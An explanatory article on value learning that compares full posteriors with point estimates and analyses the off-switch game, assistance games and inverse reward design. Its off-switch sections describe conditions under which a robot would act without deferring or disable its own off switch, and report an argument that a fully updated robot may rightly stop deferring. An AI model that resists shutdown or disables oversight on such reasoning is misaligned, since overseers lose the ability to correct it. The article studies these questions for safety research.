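# Uncertainty about human preferences in value learning: full posteriors versus point estimates

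## What a posterior and a point estimate are, and when they lead to different choices

Value learning is the part of AI research that tries to build systems that use evidence such as people's choices, corrections and demonstrations to infer what they want. It is needed because people can rarely write down everything they want from a machine. For example, a robot told to reach the door quickly will cross wet paint if nobody mentioned the paint. The people whose preferences a system should serve are its principals. The system tries to learn a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or response a number for how much the principal wants it.

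The evidence is nearly always consistent with several reward functions. A system can keep a probability for each candidate, or it can choose one and act as if that one were certainly right. Statisticians call the probabilities after the evidence the posterior, and those before it the prior. The single chosen reward function is a point estimate, which takes less computation and is easier to use. Whether the posterior is worth the extra computation depends on what the system has to do next, and for one common kind of task both approaches lead to the same plan.

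### From choices to probabilities

A choice is evidence about a reward function only if one assumes something about how people choose. That assumption is the human model. The usual one supposes that people tend to pick better options but sometimes slip, and that they slip more often when the options are close in value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a single formula of this kind, Boltzmann choice, covers most of the evidence that researchers had learned from. If v(c, R) is the value of option c under reward function R, the probability that a person picks c is

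P(c | R) = exp(β · v(c, R)) / Σ exp(β · v(c′, R))

where the sum runs over all the options c′ open to the person. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person comes ever closer to always picking the best option.

People can make choices without being given a list of options. Someone who demonstrates a route to a robot has in effect chosen it over every other route, and someone who pushes the robot's arm aside has chosen the new motion over the old one. In a task with many steps, the value of an action is normally the total reward a person can expect from taking it and then acting as well as possible, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

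With only two options, a and b, the formula shrinks to the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a over b | R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [R(a) − R(b)]))

This is the standard human model for training large language models. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers then adjust a neural network, the reward model, until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which gives a point estimate.

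The Boltzmann formula has some support. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists experiments in which it predicted human actions well or allowed accurate learning from demonstrations. The formula is still an approximation, and a system with a wrong model of human behavior can assign nearly all probability to the wrong preference, a problem statisticians call misspecification.

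Given a prior and a human model, Bayes' rule supplies the posterior. For evidence D,

P(R | D) = P(D | R) · P(R) / P(D)

P(D | R) comes from the human model, P(R) is the prior, and P(D) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir applied Bayes' rule to an expert's demonstrations. They suggested fitting the prior to the task: a uniform prior where nothing is known, one that peaks at zero where most situations hardly matter, and one that peaks at both extremes where a few goals matter a great deal and everything else is worth little.

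Suppose there are two candidate reward functions, each with a prior probability of one half. Under the first, the principal prefers tea to coffee by one unit, and under the second, coffee to tea by one unit. Each time the principal takes tea, the odds in favour of the first candidate go up by a factor of exp(β), where β is the assumed reliability of the principal's choices. With β = 1, one cup of tea raises the first candidate's probability to 73% and a second cup raises it to 88%. With β = 3, a single cup raises it to 95%, so the same behaviour can support quite different conclusions depending on β. Since nobody can observe β directly, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, gave it a prior of its own and inferred it together with the reward function.

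Two point estimates come straight out of a posterior. The MAP estimate (for maximum a posteriori) is the candidate with the highest posterior probability. The posterior mean is the average of all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities:

R̄ = Σ P(R | D) · R

After one cup of tea with β = 1, the MAP estimate puts tea a full unit ahead of coffee, while the mean puts it 0.46 ahead. With a uniform prior, the MAP estimate is also the reward function that makes the evidence most probable, which is the one ordinary reward-model training is meant to find. Ramachandran and Amir preferred the mean because a posterior over reward functions typically has several peaks, and the highest peak may not be representative. Later researchers have argued for the MAP estimate.

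With two candidates anyone can do the sum by hand. Realistic problems have infinitely many, and with demonstrations each candidate brings a planning problem that the system must solve before it can say how probable the expert's actions were. As *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, an exact formula for the posterior is generally out of reach. Researchers approximate it in four main ways:

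- Sampling moves step by step through the space of reward functions, accepting or rejecting each move according to the ratio of the two posterior probabilities, so that it visits probable reward functions more often.
- Variational inference takes a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and adjusts the parameters until one member lies as close as possible to the posterior.
- The Laplace approximation finds the MAP estimate and places a bell curve there, with a width that matches how sharply the posterior falls away from its peak.
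- An ensemble consists of several models that researchers train separately on the same task, and the disagreement among them serves as the measure of uncertainty.

### Why evidence seldom settles on one reward function

Even with unlimited data, the posterior generally does not shrink to a point. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every response changes no prediction, and no number of comparisons can determine the right baseline. If β is unknown, comparisons cannot determine the scale either, because doubling all the rewards and halving β gives the same probabilities.

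Those two gaps are harmless for most purposes, but others are more serious. Ramachandran and Amir describe an expert who moves among four states and keeps returning to one of them. From that state, the expert's preferred action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. The expert could value the state itself, or could value either of the two others and return only for another chance to reach it.

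*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly what several kinds of evidence cannot determine about a reward function, even with infinite data. Potential shaping is one of two kinds of change to the reward function that cannot be detected from the behaviour of an expert who follows the Boltzmann formula with a known β. It adds a bonus on entering a state and subtracts it on leaving. The bonuses cancel along any path, apart from a fixed amount at the start, so the best behaviour stays the same in every environment.

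The other kind of change shifts reward between the possible results of a single action while keeping the average constant, and it does cause problems when the environment changes. Suppose an action succeeds half the time. A reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a flat reward of 5, so an expert who maximizes average reward acts the same under both. If the system moves to an environment where the action succeeds nine times in ten, the action is worth 9 under the first reward function but still 5 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the new environment responds differently to an action, then for any value you choose, some reward function fits all the old evidence and gives the action that value. The proof assumes that reward can depend on an action's result as well as on the action itself, which is a natural modelling choice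 for most tasks but not the only one.

They also found that a person who follows the Boltzmann formula reveals more about their preferences than a person who never makes mistakes. The rate of mistakes shows how close two options are in value, whereas flawless comparisons show only which option is better. This holds only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

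### When the whole posterior and its mean give the same plan

So the posterior will usually stay spread out. But for one large class of problems, a system that plans with a single reward function can do as well as one that plans with the whole posterior, and the proof takes only a few lines.

Take a known environment and a policy π, meaning a rule for what to do in each state. The policy and the environment together determine how often the system can expect to pass through each state s. Write d(s, π) for that expected number of visits, with later visits counting for less. The value of the policy under a reward function R is then

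V(π, R) = Σ d(s, π) · R(s)

The visits do not depend on R, so the value is a weighted sum of the rewards. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, and therefore

E[V(π, R)] = Σ d(s, π) · E[R(s)] = V(π, R̄)

where E stands for the average over the posterior. A system that keeps the whole posterior and wants the highest expected reward maximises the left-hand side. A system that keeps only the posterior mean maximises the right-hand side. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the same policy comes out best.

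This is essentially the argument Ramachandran and Amir gave in 2007. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the result in terms of regret, the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best policy for the true reward function would have achieved. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward function also has the lowest expected regret, because the best achievable value under each candidate reward function does not depend on the policy the system chooses. Ramachandran and Amir stated their theorem more broadly, for losses that are p-norms of the shortfall across starting states, but their proof supports it only for p = 1, where the loss is a plain sum. With p = 2 and two starting states, a policy that makes both its mistakes under the same candidate reward function can have a lower expected loss than the policy that is optimal for the mean.

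The result applies only to planning. A system still needs the posterior, or an approximation to it, to compute the mean and to learn from new evidence, because Bayes' rule cannot update a mean alone. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to write a separate reward function for each of several training environments. They treated these functions as evidence about the true one and planned with the posterior mean. Participants needed 51.4% less time than people who had to write one reward function for all the environments at once, and regret in new environments was 69.8% lower. Ratner and colleagues acknowledged that their planner ignores uncertainty about the reward.

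The MAP estimate has no such guarantee. For example, a travel assistant might have to book a holiday for its principal. Under hypothesis 1, the principal loves the beach and hates the mountains, and under hypothesis 2, the reverse is true. Option A is the beach, option B is the mountains, and option C is a city break that the principal would find tolerable under either hypothesis.

| Option | Value under hypothesis 1 (probability 0.6) | Value under hypothesis 2 (probability 0.4) | Posterior mean |
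|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| B | −20 | 10 | −8 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A system that uses the MAP estimate treats hypothesis 1 as true and books A, which gains 10 under that hypothesis but has an expected value of −2 under the full posterior. A system that uses the mean and a system that keeps the whole posterior both book C, which has an expected value of 2, as the proof implies.

The averages in the last column make sense only if a point under hypothesis 1 is worth the same as a point under hypothesis 2. If we halve every number in the hypothesis 2 column, a principal with those preferences still ranks the three holidays in the same order, but the mean for A rises to 2, the mean for C falls to 1.6, and the assistant books the beach. Boutilier (2003) pointed out that a decision based on an average over possible utility functions depends on the scale chosen for each one. With Boltzmann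 choice, the assumed β sets that scale, so the decision depends heavily on a number nobody can observe.

### Where the posterior and its mean part ways

The proof assumed that the system picks its policy once and gets no more evidence. Suppose instead that the assistant can ask the principal which holiday appeals more, that the answer is reliable, and that asking reduces the payoff by 1. A system that keeps the posterior can work out that it will book A after one answer and B after the other, for a payoff of 10 either way. Asking therefore yields 9, compared with 2 for booking C straight away, and would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the payoff by less than 8.

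A system that treats the mean as certain has no reason to ask. By its reckoning A is worth −2, B is worth −8 and C is worth 2, no answer could change these figures, and a question would only turn 2 into 1. The MAP system does not ask either, since it already counts on 10 from the beach. In general, if the system can wait for an answer before it picks a policy,

E[max V(π, R̄ after the answer)] ≥ max V(π, R̄)

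where each maximum is over policies and the average on the left is over the possible answers. The difference between the two sides is the value of the information, and the mean alone does not contain what one needs to compute it.

An assistant that keeps the posterior should ask only when the answer is likely to be reliable enough to justify the question. Suppose the principal correctly names the better of A and B only 80% of the time, which on this scale corresponds to a β of about 0.046. The assistant books A if the answer is the beach, but books C if the answer is the mountains, because the evidence is still too weak to risk B. The expected result after the deduction for asking is 3.08, which is still better than the 2 from booking C without asking. If the principal is right only 70% of the time, the expected result of asking drops to 1.72, and the assistant should book C without asking.

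*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) applies the same idea to robots. The robot asks a person which of two actions is better, and the method chooses what to ask and when to ask it so that the question has the greatest expected value. Assistance games take the idea further. They treat the whole interaction as a game between an assistant and a user who share a goal that the assistant cannot observe, so anything the user does may carry information about that goal. But according to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), these games require solving intractable decision problems under uncertainty, and earlier researchers had explored them only in simple settings.

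Risk aversion also breaks the equivalence, even when no more evidence will come. Suppose there is a fourth holiday, D, worth 15 under hypothesis 1 and −10 under hypothesis 2. Its mean is 5, so a system that maximises expected reward prefers it to C, but a cautious principal may not. A common way to measure caution is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over a given share of the worst cases. Over the worst 10% of cases, D scores −10 and C scores 2, so a system that maximises CVaR books C. It prefers C until the share reaches about 77%, above which the share includes enough of D's good cases for it to prefer D. The step in the proof that replaced R with its average fails here because CVaR depends on how bad the worst cases are, which can't be recovered from the mean. A holiday worth 5 under both hypotheses would have the same mean as D but none of its risk.

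*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for both of these departures. Its learned policy can maximize expected return or a risk-averse measure such as CVaR. The system can work from a fixed set of demonstrations or choose the starting point of the next one to reduce its uncertainty or improve its performance as much as possible.

The remaining case is a system that must report how sure it is. The report may go to an overseer, a person who checks the system and can correct or stop it. An overseer who reads that the beach is worth −2 will expect a slightly disappointing holiday, but the principal will either love it or hate it, depending on which hypothesis is true. With the posterior, the system can give a more useful report: a 60% chance of a very good result and a 40% chance of a very bad one.

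Such reports have to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of evidence, and more evidence can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in people's choices, because they make mistakes or disagree, and more evidence of the same kind does not remove it. A reward model that is a point estimate can express aleatoric uncertainty. When it gives two responses nearly equal scores, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a nearly even split. But the scores may be close because a thousand people compared the two responses and split evenly, or because nobody has compared anything like them. The point estimate is about 50% in both cases, but with a uniform prior on the share of people who prefer the first response, a 90% interval for that share runs from 47% to 53% in the first case and from 5% to 95% in the second.

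A stated probability is useful to an overseer only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often such predictions come true. When a calibrated system makes predictions with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Coverage is the equivalent measure for intervals, the share of cases in which the truth falls inside the stated range. A 90% interval should contain the truth in 90% of cases. If it does so in only 60%, the system is overconfident, even if it computed its posterior carefully.

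Researchers can check this fairly easily for choices by holding back some comparisons and seeing how well the system predicts them. Reward functions are harder to check because nobody can directly observe a principal's true reward function. Ramachandran and Amir avoided this problem by simulating experts whose rewards they had generated themselves. In one small task with 16 states, they plotted samples from their posterior beside the rewards that would have produced the expert's behaviour, and the two sets of points looked very similar. They compared the plots only by eye and did not measure how often a stated interval contained the truth.

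## The off-switch game: uncertainty as a reason to defer

A robot can get more evidence about what its principal wants by asking before it acts. It can also announce a plan and leave the principal able to stop it, because a person who lets a plan go ahead has shown something about what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to work out when a robot has a reason to leave its own off switch working. The paper addresses the worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it will achieve less of that goal once it is off.

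The off-switch game is a very small assistance game (also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the kind of shared-goal game introduced in the previous section.

### The moves and the payoffs

The robot is considering one action, worth U to the person, where U can be positive or negative. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either presses the off switch or lets the action go ahead. Switching off is worth 0, and both players receive the same payoff.

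| Robot's move | Payoff if the person would press the switch | Payoff if the person would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative, so waiting pays max(U, 0). Without waiting, the best the robot can do is act if its average for U is positive and switch itself off if not. The difference is

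gain from deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from deferring can never be negative, for the same reason that free information could not hurt the travel assistant. The robot's belief about U has an average upside, G = E[max(U, 0)], and an average downside, L = E[max(−U, 0)]. Since E[U] = G − L, the gain is the smaller of G and L. By deferring, a robot that would otherwise have acted avoids the average downside L, and one that would otherwise have switched itself off gains the average upside G.

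The robot has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain about the sign of U. With a point estimate, U has a single value, so either G or L is zero and so is the gain from deferring. The robot is then indifferent between deferring and following its own judgement. The gain can also be zero with a wide posterior. A robot that puts U somewhere between 1 and 10 is very unsure how good the action is, but it already knows that a rational person will approve.

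The robot must also treat the person's decision as evidence about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the person with a bolt of lightning. If lightning switches the robot off with probability q regardless of U, waiting is worth (1 − q) · E[U], which is never more than the value of the better of acting and switching off.

### A person who makes mistakes

Suppose two robots both have a normal distribution over U with mean 1. The uncertain robot has a standard deviation of 2, and the confident robot has one of 0.5. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

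G = μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. L is then G − μ. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the stakes, the gain for a robot that would otherwise act becomes (1 − e) · L − e · G.

| Robot's belief about U | G | L | Gain if the person never errs | Gain if the person errs 5% of the time | Error rate above which the robot acts alone |
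|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, standard deviation 2 | 1.396 | 0.396 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 22% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | −0.05 | 0.4% |
| Point estimate of 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | 0% |

With an error rate of 5%, the uncertain robot still defers, while the confident robot has the same best guess but acts alone, exactly as a robot using a point estimate would. If the evidence supports a standard deviation of 2 but a faulty calculation produces 0.5, the overconfidence alone makes the robot act instead of deferring, which leaves the principal worse off by 0.31 on average.

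In this example, overstating uncertainty loses less value than understating it. A robot that should have a standard deviation of 0.5 but works with 2 will defer when it should act, losing about 0.05 in value. That asymmetry depends on the numbers, but in simulations where the robot received a noisy reading of U, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it produced the most value when its stated uncertainty matched the true posterior. A stronger incentive to defer reduced value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. The researchers concluded that designers should represent uncertainty accurately rather than inflate it to make a robot more obedient.

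Their own model of human error is the Boltzmann formula, applied to a choice between U and 0, so costly mistakes are rare. (They define β the other way up, so that larger values mean a less reliable person.) If the robot's belief is normal, the gain is

σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction)

The slope is how quickly the probability of permission rises with U, and a correction is a decision that overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on U, and the subtracted term is what it would lose if they came at random. With β = 1, the uncertain robot gets 0.56 − 0.35 = 0.21 from deferring and the confident robot gets 0.05 − 0.28 = −0.23, so the uncertain robot still defers and the confident robot still does not.

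A robot should sometimes refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the toddler has little idea when to stop it, so putting a big red button within the child's reach would be irresponsible.

### How much of the posterior the decision uses

Bell curves and Boltzmann choice make the calculation neat, but neither has to be true. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed the robot any belief about U and showed that its choice depends on only five statistics. These are the probability that U is positive, the average of U when it is positive, the average when it is negative, and the person's reliability in each of those two cases. Write p for the probability that U is positive, u₊ and u₋ for the two averages, and r₊ and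 r₋ for the two reliabilities. Then

value of deferring = p · r₊ · u₊ + (1 − p) · (1 − r₋) · u₋

If the robot defers, a good action contributes to the expected value only when the person correctly allows it, and a bad action only when the person allows it by mistake. Acting at once is worth p · u₊ + (1 − p) · u₋, where p is the probability that the action is good, and u₊ and u₋ are the values of a good and a bad action.

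For the uncertain robot, p is 0.69, u₊ is 2.02 and u₋ is −1.28. If we replaced its bell curve with a biased coin that gives 2.02 with probability 0.69 and −1.28 otherwise, then with a 5% error rate the robot would make the same choice for the same expected payoff. To make this decision, it therefore needs the correct probability below zero and the correct average loss there, which a MAP estimate does not contain, but it does not need a full posterior.

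The theorem is worded broadly, but its proof multiplies average reliability by average stakes, which is correct only if the person is equally reliable about large and small stakes of the same sign. Boltzmann choice breaks this condition. For the uncertain robot and a person with β = 1, the average reliabilities are about 82% and 74%. Putting these into the formula gives a gain of 0.04, but the exact gain is 0.21, because most of the errors concern actions that hardly matter. Five numbers are still enough if the reliabilities give more weight to the cases with more at stake.

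Leaving out information about the stakes shortens the list further. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) recasts the game with two probabilities, one for the robot's belief about which option is better and one for whether the person acts rationally. If good and bad actions are equally far from zero, the robot should defer when the person is more likely to be right than it is. But a small chance of a disaster can justify deferring even to a person who is less reliable than the robot, and the two probabilities don't include how bad the disaster would be.

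The five statistics also apply to only one proposed action. Other actions have different upsides and downsides, and new evidence changes all five numbers, so a robot that faces many decisions still needs something close to a posterior to calculate them.

### Learning from comparisons before deciding

In the original game, the robot starts with a belief. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a step in which the robot acquires that belief. The person first sends a message made up of pairwise choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The robot uses these choices to update a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and then decides whether to carry out a new option, keep the existing one or defer to the person. The person is boundedly rational, in that a random error affects each judgement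 of value, both in the message and in the final decision, so they are most likely to mix up options of similar value.

The results match those of 2016. Deferring is always optimal if the person is rational and the robot is uncertain, and never optimal if the person makes errors and the robot has no uncertainty. If the person makes errors and the robot is uncertain, whether deferring is optimal depends on the numbers. Benavoli and colleagues also add a penalty for communication. A robot with a point estimate would otherwise do equally well by deferring to a rational person or bypassing them, but any penalty makes it bypass even someone who never makes a mistake.

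Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly generated utility function and 30 noisy comparisons, to see how good an approximation to the posterior has to be. A robot that used the MAP estimate never deferred, as the proof implies. Robots that used a Laplace approximation, a more accurate bell-curve approximation called expectation propagation, or samples from the exact form of the posterior made broadly similar decisions, with the sampling robot's closest to optimal. In this setting, an approximation that took little computation captured most of the benefit. But the simulated people followed the model that the robots assumed, so the experiment tests for errors of computation, not errors from a wrong model or prior. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a prior known to both sides is unlikely in real applications.

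A person's apparent mistakes can also come from the way the robot asks. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider people who have more than one standard of value. Such a person may find one option better by one standard and worse by another, with no answer as to which is better overall. If the robot insists on a choice, the person may pick at random and pick differently the next time. The robot then concludes that the person is unreliable, which weakens its reason to defer. They propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable and learning several utility functions at once. In a demonstration with two hidden utility functions and 100 such choices, the posterior recovered both, up to changes of scale that would not alter any choice.

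*The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values are incommensurable. It argues that uncertainty about which utility function a person has is different from uncertainty about whether the person has one at all. A posterior over single utility functions represents only the first kind of uncertainty. Learning several functions partly addresses this, but still assumes that the person's values are a fixed set of functions.

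### A person who knows less than the robot

The guarantee for a rational person also assumes that the person knows U, but in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), each side sees only part of the situation. In their example, a person wants to delete some files, and an assistant has obtained code for the job. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

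| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 1.75, the highest the pair can achieve. So even a perfectly rational person with the same goals as the assistant is better off if the assistant sometimes acts without asking.

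Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows. Otherwise, surprisingly, giving the person more information, or the assistant less, sometimes means that the assistant should defer less under the best plan. They kept the assumption that both sides share the same payoffs, which Carey had dropped in 2018 to build counterexamples to the original result.

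### When the robot has learned all it can

The gain from deferring is a value of information, so it shrinks as the robot gets information from elsewhere. For the earlier uncertain robot, with a mean of 1 and a person who errs 5% of the time, deferring is better than acting alone only while the standard deviation is above about 0.88. Suppose that each further observation of the person's behaviour measures U with a standard error of 2, and that the mean happens to stay at 1. The robot still defers after four observations but acts alone after five. A robot that has learned enough therefore has no reason to defer, which critics call the problem of fully updated deference.

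Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision about the switch. If there are other sources of information, they write, the robot may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Suppose the robot can learn U exactly by giving up c units of utility. Disabling the switch first and acting only if U is positive is then worth G − c, while deferring to a person who errs with probability e is worth (1 − e) · G − e · L. A robot that is still uncertain about U should therefore disable its switch whenever c is below e · (G + L), which is about 0.09 with the numbers above. If the person never errs, the robot has no reason to disable the switch for any positive c.

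Building a robot that expects to learn nothing more would probably not fix this. The robot defers only because the person's decision carries information about U, and if that decision does, the person's other behaviour probably does too. If no behaviour carries information, then pressing the switch is not evidence either. The robot would then average over its remaining uncertainty and act as if the posterior mean were certain, as in the planning result of the previous section.

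Defenders of assistance games reply that a fully updated robot may be right to stop deferring. In the standard illustration of the problem, the robot considers three candidate reward functions, none of which is the person's. If the robot's prior includes the true reward function and its model of the person is sound, a robot that has seen all the evidence and still thinks shutdown would be harmful is probably correct, and a more capable robot should make fewer mistakes about this. On this view, the fault is misspecification, and any competitive pressure to build systems that act effectively without keeping their beliefs accurate makes it worse.

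This reply is convincing within the game, because a robot with the right prior and the right human model serves its principal better on average by acting alone when the gain from deferring is negative. But the reply assumes that people have got the prior and the human model right, and they want an off switch largely because they doubt that they have.

Some alignment researchers accept the diagnosis but draw the opposite lesson. They had hoped that corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction, would protect people even if value learning gave the wrong answer. Uncertainty about the reward function cannot provide that protection in the long run, because the robot still depends on value learning giving the right answer in the limit if it is to end up doing what people want. They allow that uncertainty could help for a while, if the limit is far away or if models of human behaviour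 improve as fast as the systems that use them. They are less hopeful that it would help with the most extreme failures, since no realistic posterior would leave a capable system unsure whether people want to stay alive.

The objection seems to show that uncertainty does protect us, but only temporarily. The robot defers while its belief stays wide and stops once it becomes confident, whether or not that confidence is justified. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) similarly argues that an AI agent might not value learning at all, or might value learning without being certain to learn our actual preferences.

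An alternative is to make obedience to a shutdown instruction part of the objective, so that it does not depend on what the robot still has to learn, but this is difficult. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems which suggest that agents satisfying some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to prevent or cause their shutdown button being pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off in other ways. Benavoli and colleagues, in their paper on incomplete preferences, propose giving the instruction lexical priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. This would remove the incentive to resist, however confident the robot became. But they point out that the value of shutting down must depend on what the person has just said, which is hard to learn from preference data.

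### Larger assistance games

The off-switch game has one action and one unknown number. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled assistance games up to building houses in Minecraft, where the assistant doesn't know which house design the player has in mind. There are more than 10^400 possible designs, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier studies.

Their method, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict the player's next action and goal from the history of play. The goal prediction gives a probability for each type of block at each location in the building area. During training, a search procedure uses the network's predictions to find good moves. The block probabilities contain much less information than a full posterior over houses because they leave out which blocks tend to occur together. But as with the five statistics, this part of the posterior is enough for the decision,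 because the reward counts correct blocks one at a time and the expected reward of placing any one block can be calculated from the separate probabilities.

With a simulated player, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained to imitate a human expert built about 3%. People who played with the assistants rated AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator at 1.7 and a human expert at 4.0. These results are good evidence that large assistance games are tractable, but they do not isolate the value of keeping a distribution over what the player wants, since the two AI assistants also differed in how they learned to act.

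The assistant learned from corrections. After it built some walls too high, a player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the rest. But players had no off switch, so the study did not test whether such an assistant would avoid disabling one.

The choice of human model made a large difference. Laidlaw and colleagues trained two models of the player to maximise reward, one of them an approximation to Boltzmann choice, and both predicted real players' actions badly. The Boltzmann-like model had a prediction error of about 12, compared with 1.9 for the best imitation model. For the final assistant, they used a model that combined imitation with planning.

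*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first guarantees for learning to play these games. In its setting, a person and an assistant interact over many rounds. The person's preference can change from round to round, though not in response to earlier play. The assistant sees the person's action and the resulting reward, but never the preference itself. The paper's algorithms eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The assistant can achieve this without a posterior, by using a general-purpose learning algorithm that adjusts its response to each human action according to past rewards.

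Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a class of games that a system can solve exactly in a single step, and their example shows how ordinary Bayesian updating can leave a person unable to correct a robot. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and each has one block left to place. Suppose the L shape needs one more block at the side and one on top, while the other shape needs both at the side. A person who wants the side-only shape will place their block at the side, but so will half the people who want the L shape, since they can start with either block. If the robot gave the side-only shape a prior probability of b, it now gives it 2b / (1 + b). When b is below one third, the robot still thinks the L shape is more likely and puts its block on top. If the person had put their own block on top, the robot would have been sure they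 wanted the L shape, so they get the wrong shape either way.

The solution is a different human model, in which the person chooses actions partly to inform the robot. Someone who wanted the mixed design would have put a block on top, because that leaves no doubt, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants the side-only design. As the assumed reliability of the person grows, the robot's belief in that design approaches certainty from any starting point, and the person can always steer it. The robot becomes correctable by drawing a stronger conclusion from the person's actions, without needing a wider posterior. The risk is that someone who wants the mixed design but places a side block without thinking about the robot will get the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only on this toy task.

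In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed applying assistance games to language models. Chat messages would be the actions, a second language model would play the user, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task or a set of tests for a program. The assistant's reward would depend on the whole conversation, so the assistant would have a reason to ask a clarifying question before answering.

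## Inverse reward design: caution where the stated reward was never tested

In assistance games, a robot learns its goal from what a person does during a task. For most robots, an engineer instead writes a reward function, tries it in a few situations and adjusts it until the robot behaves well. The robot then treats the function as exactly right, which amounts to using a point estimate. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed treating the written function as evidence about the intended goal. The engineer wrote it with certain environments in mind, so it is good evidence about what to do in those environments but poor evidence about what to do elsewhere.

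In the paper's running example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She does not think of lava, so her reward function contains no penalty for it. A robot that optimizes the function as written may drive straight through lava.

### How likely a designer is to write a given reward function

The reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Let w be the weights Alice really wants, w̃ the weights she writes down, and M the training environment, the one she has in mind. Write φ(w̃) for the average feature counts along the routes that a robot following w̃ would take in M. The human model is then

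P(w̃ | w, M) = exp(β · [w · φ(w̃)]) / Z(w)

Z(w) = Σ exp(β · [w · φ(w′)])

where the sum runs over every set of weights w′ that Alice could have written. This is Boltzmann choice again, with whole reward functions as the options. Alice is more likely to write a function if the behaviour it produces in the training environment is good by her own standards.

The written weights enter the formula only through the behaviour they produce in M, so the robot learns the same thing from any two reward functions that lead to the same routes there. Suppose Alice did think of lava and wrote in a penalty of 100, but her training map had no lava. The robot would draw the same conclusions as if she had written a bonus of 100.

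Other models of imperfect rewards leave out the training environment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that, given the true reward, the written reward does not depend on the environment. A robot with that model could not use the training map to tell which parts of the written reward Alice had tested.

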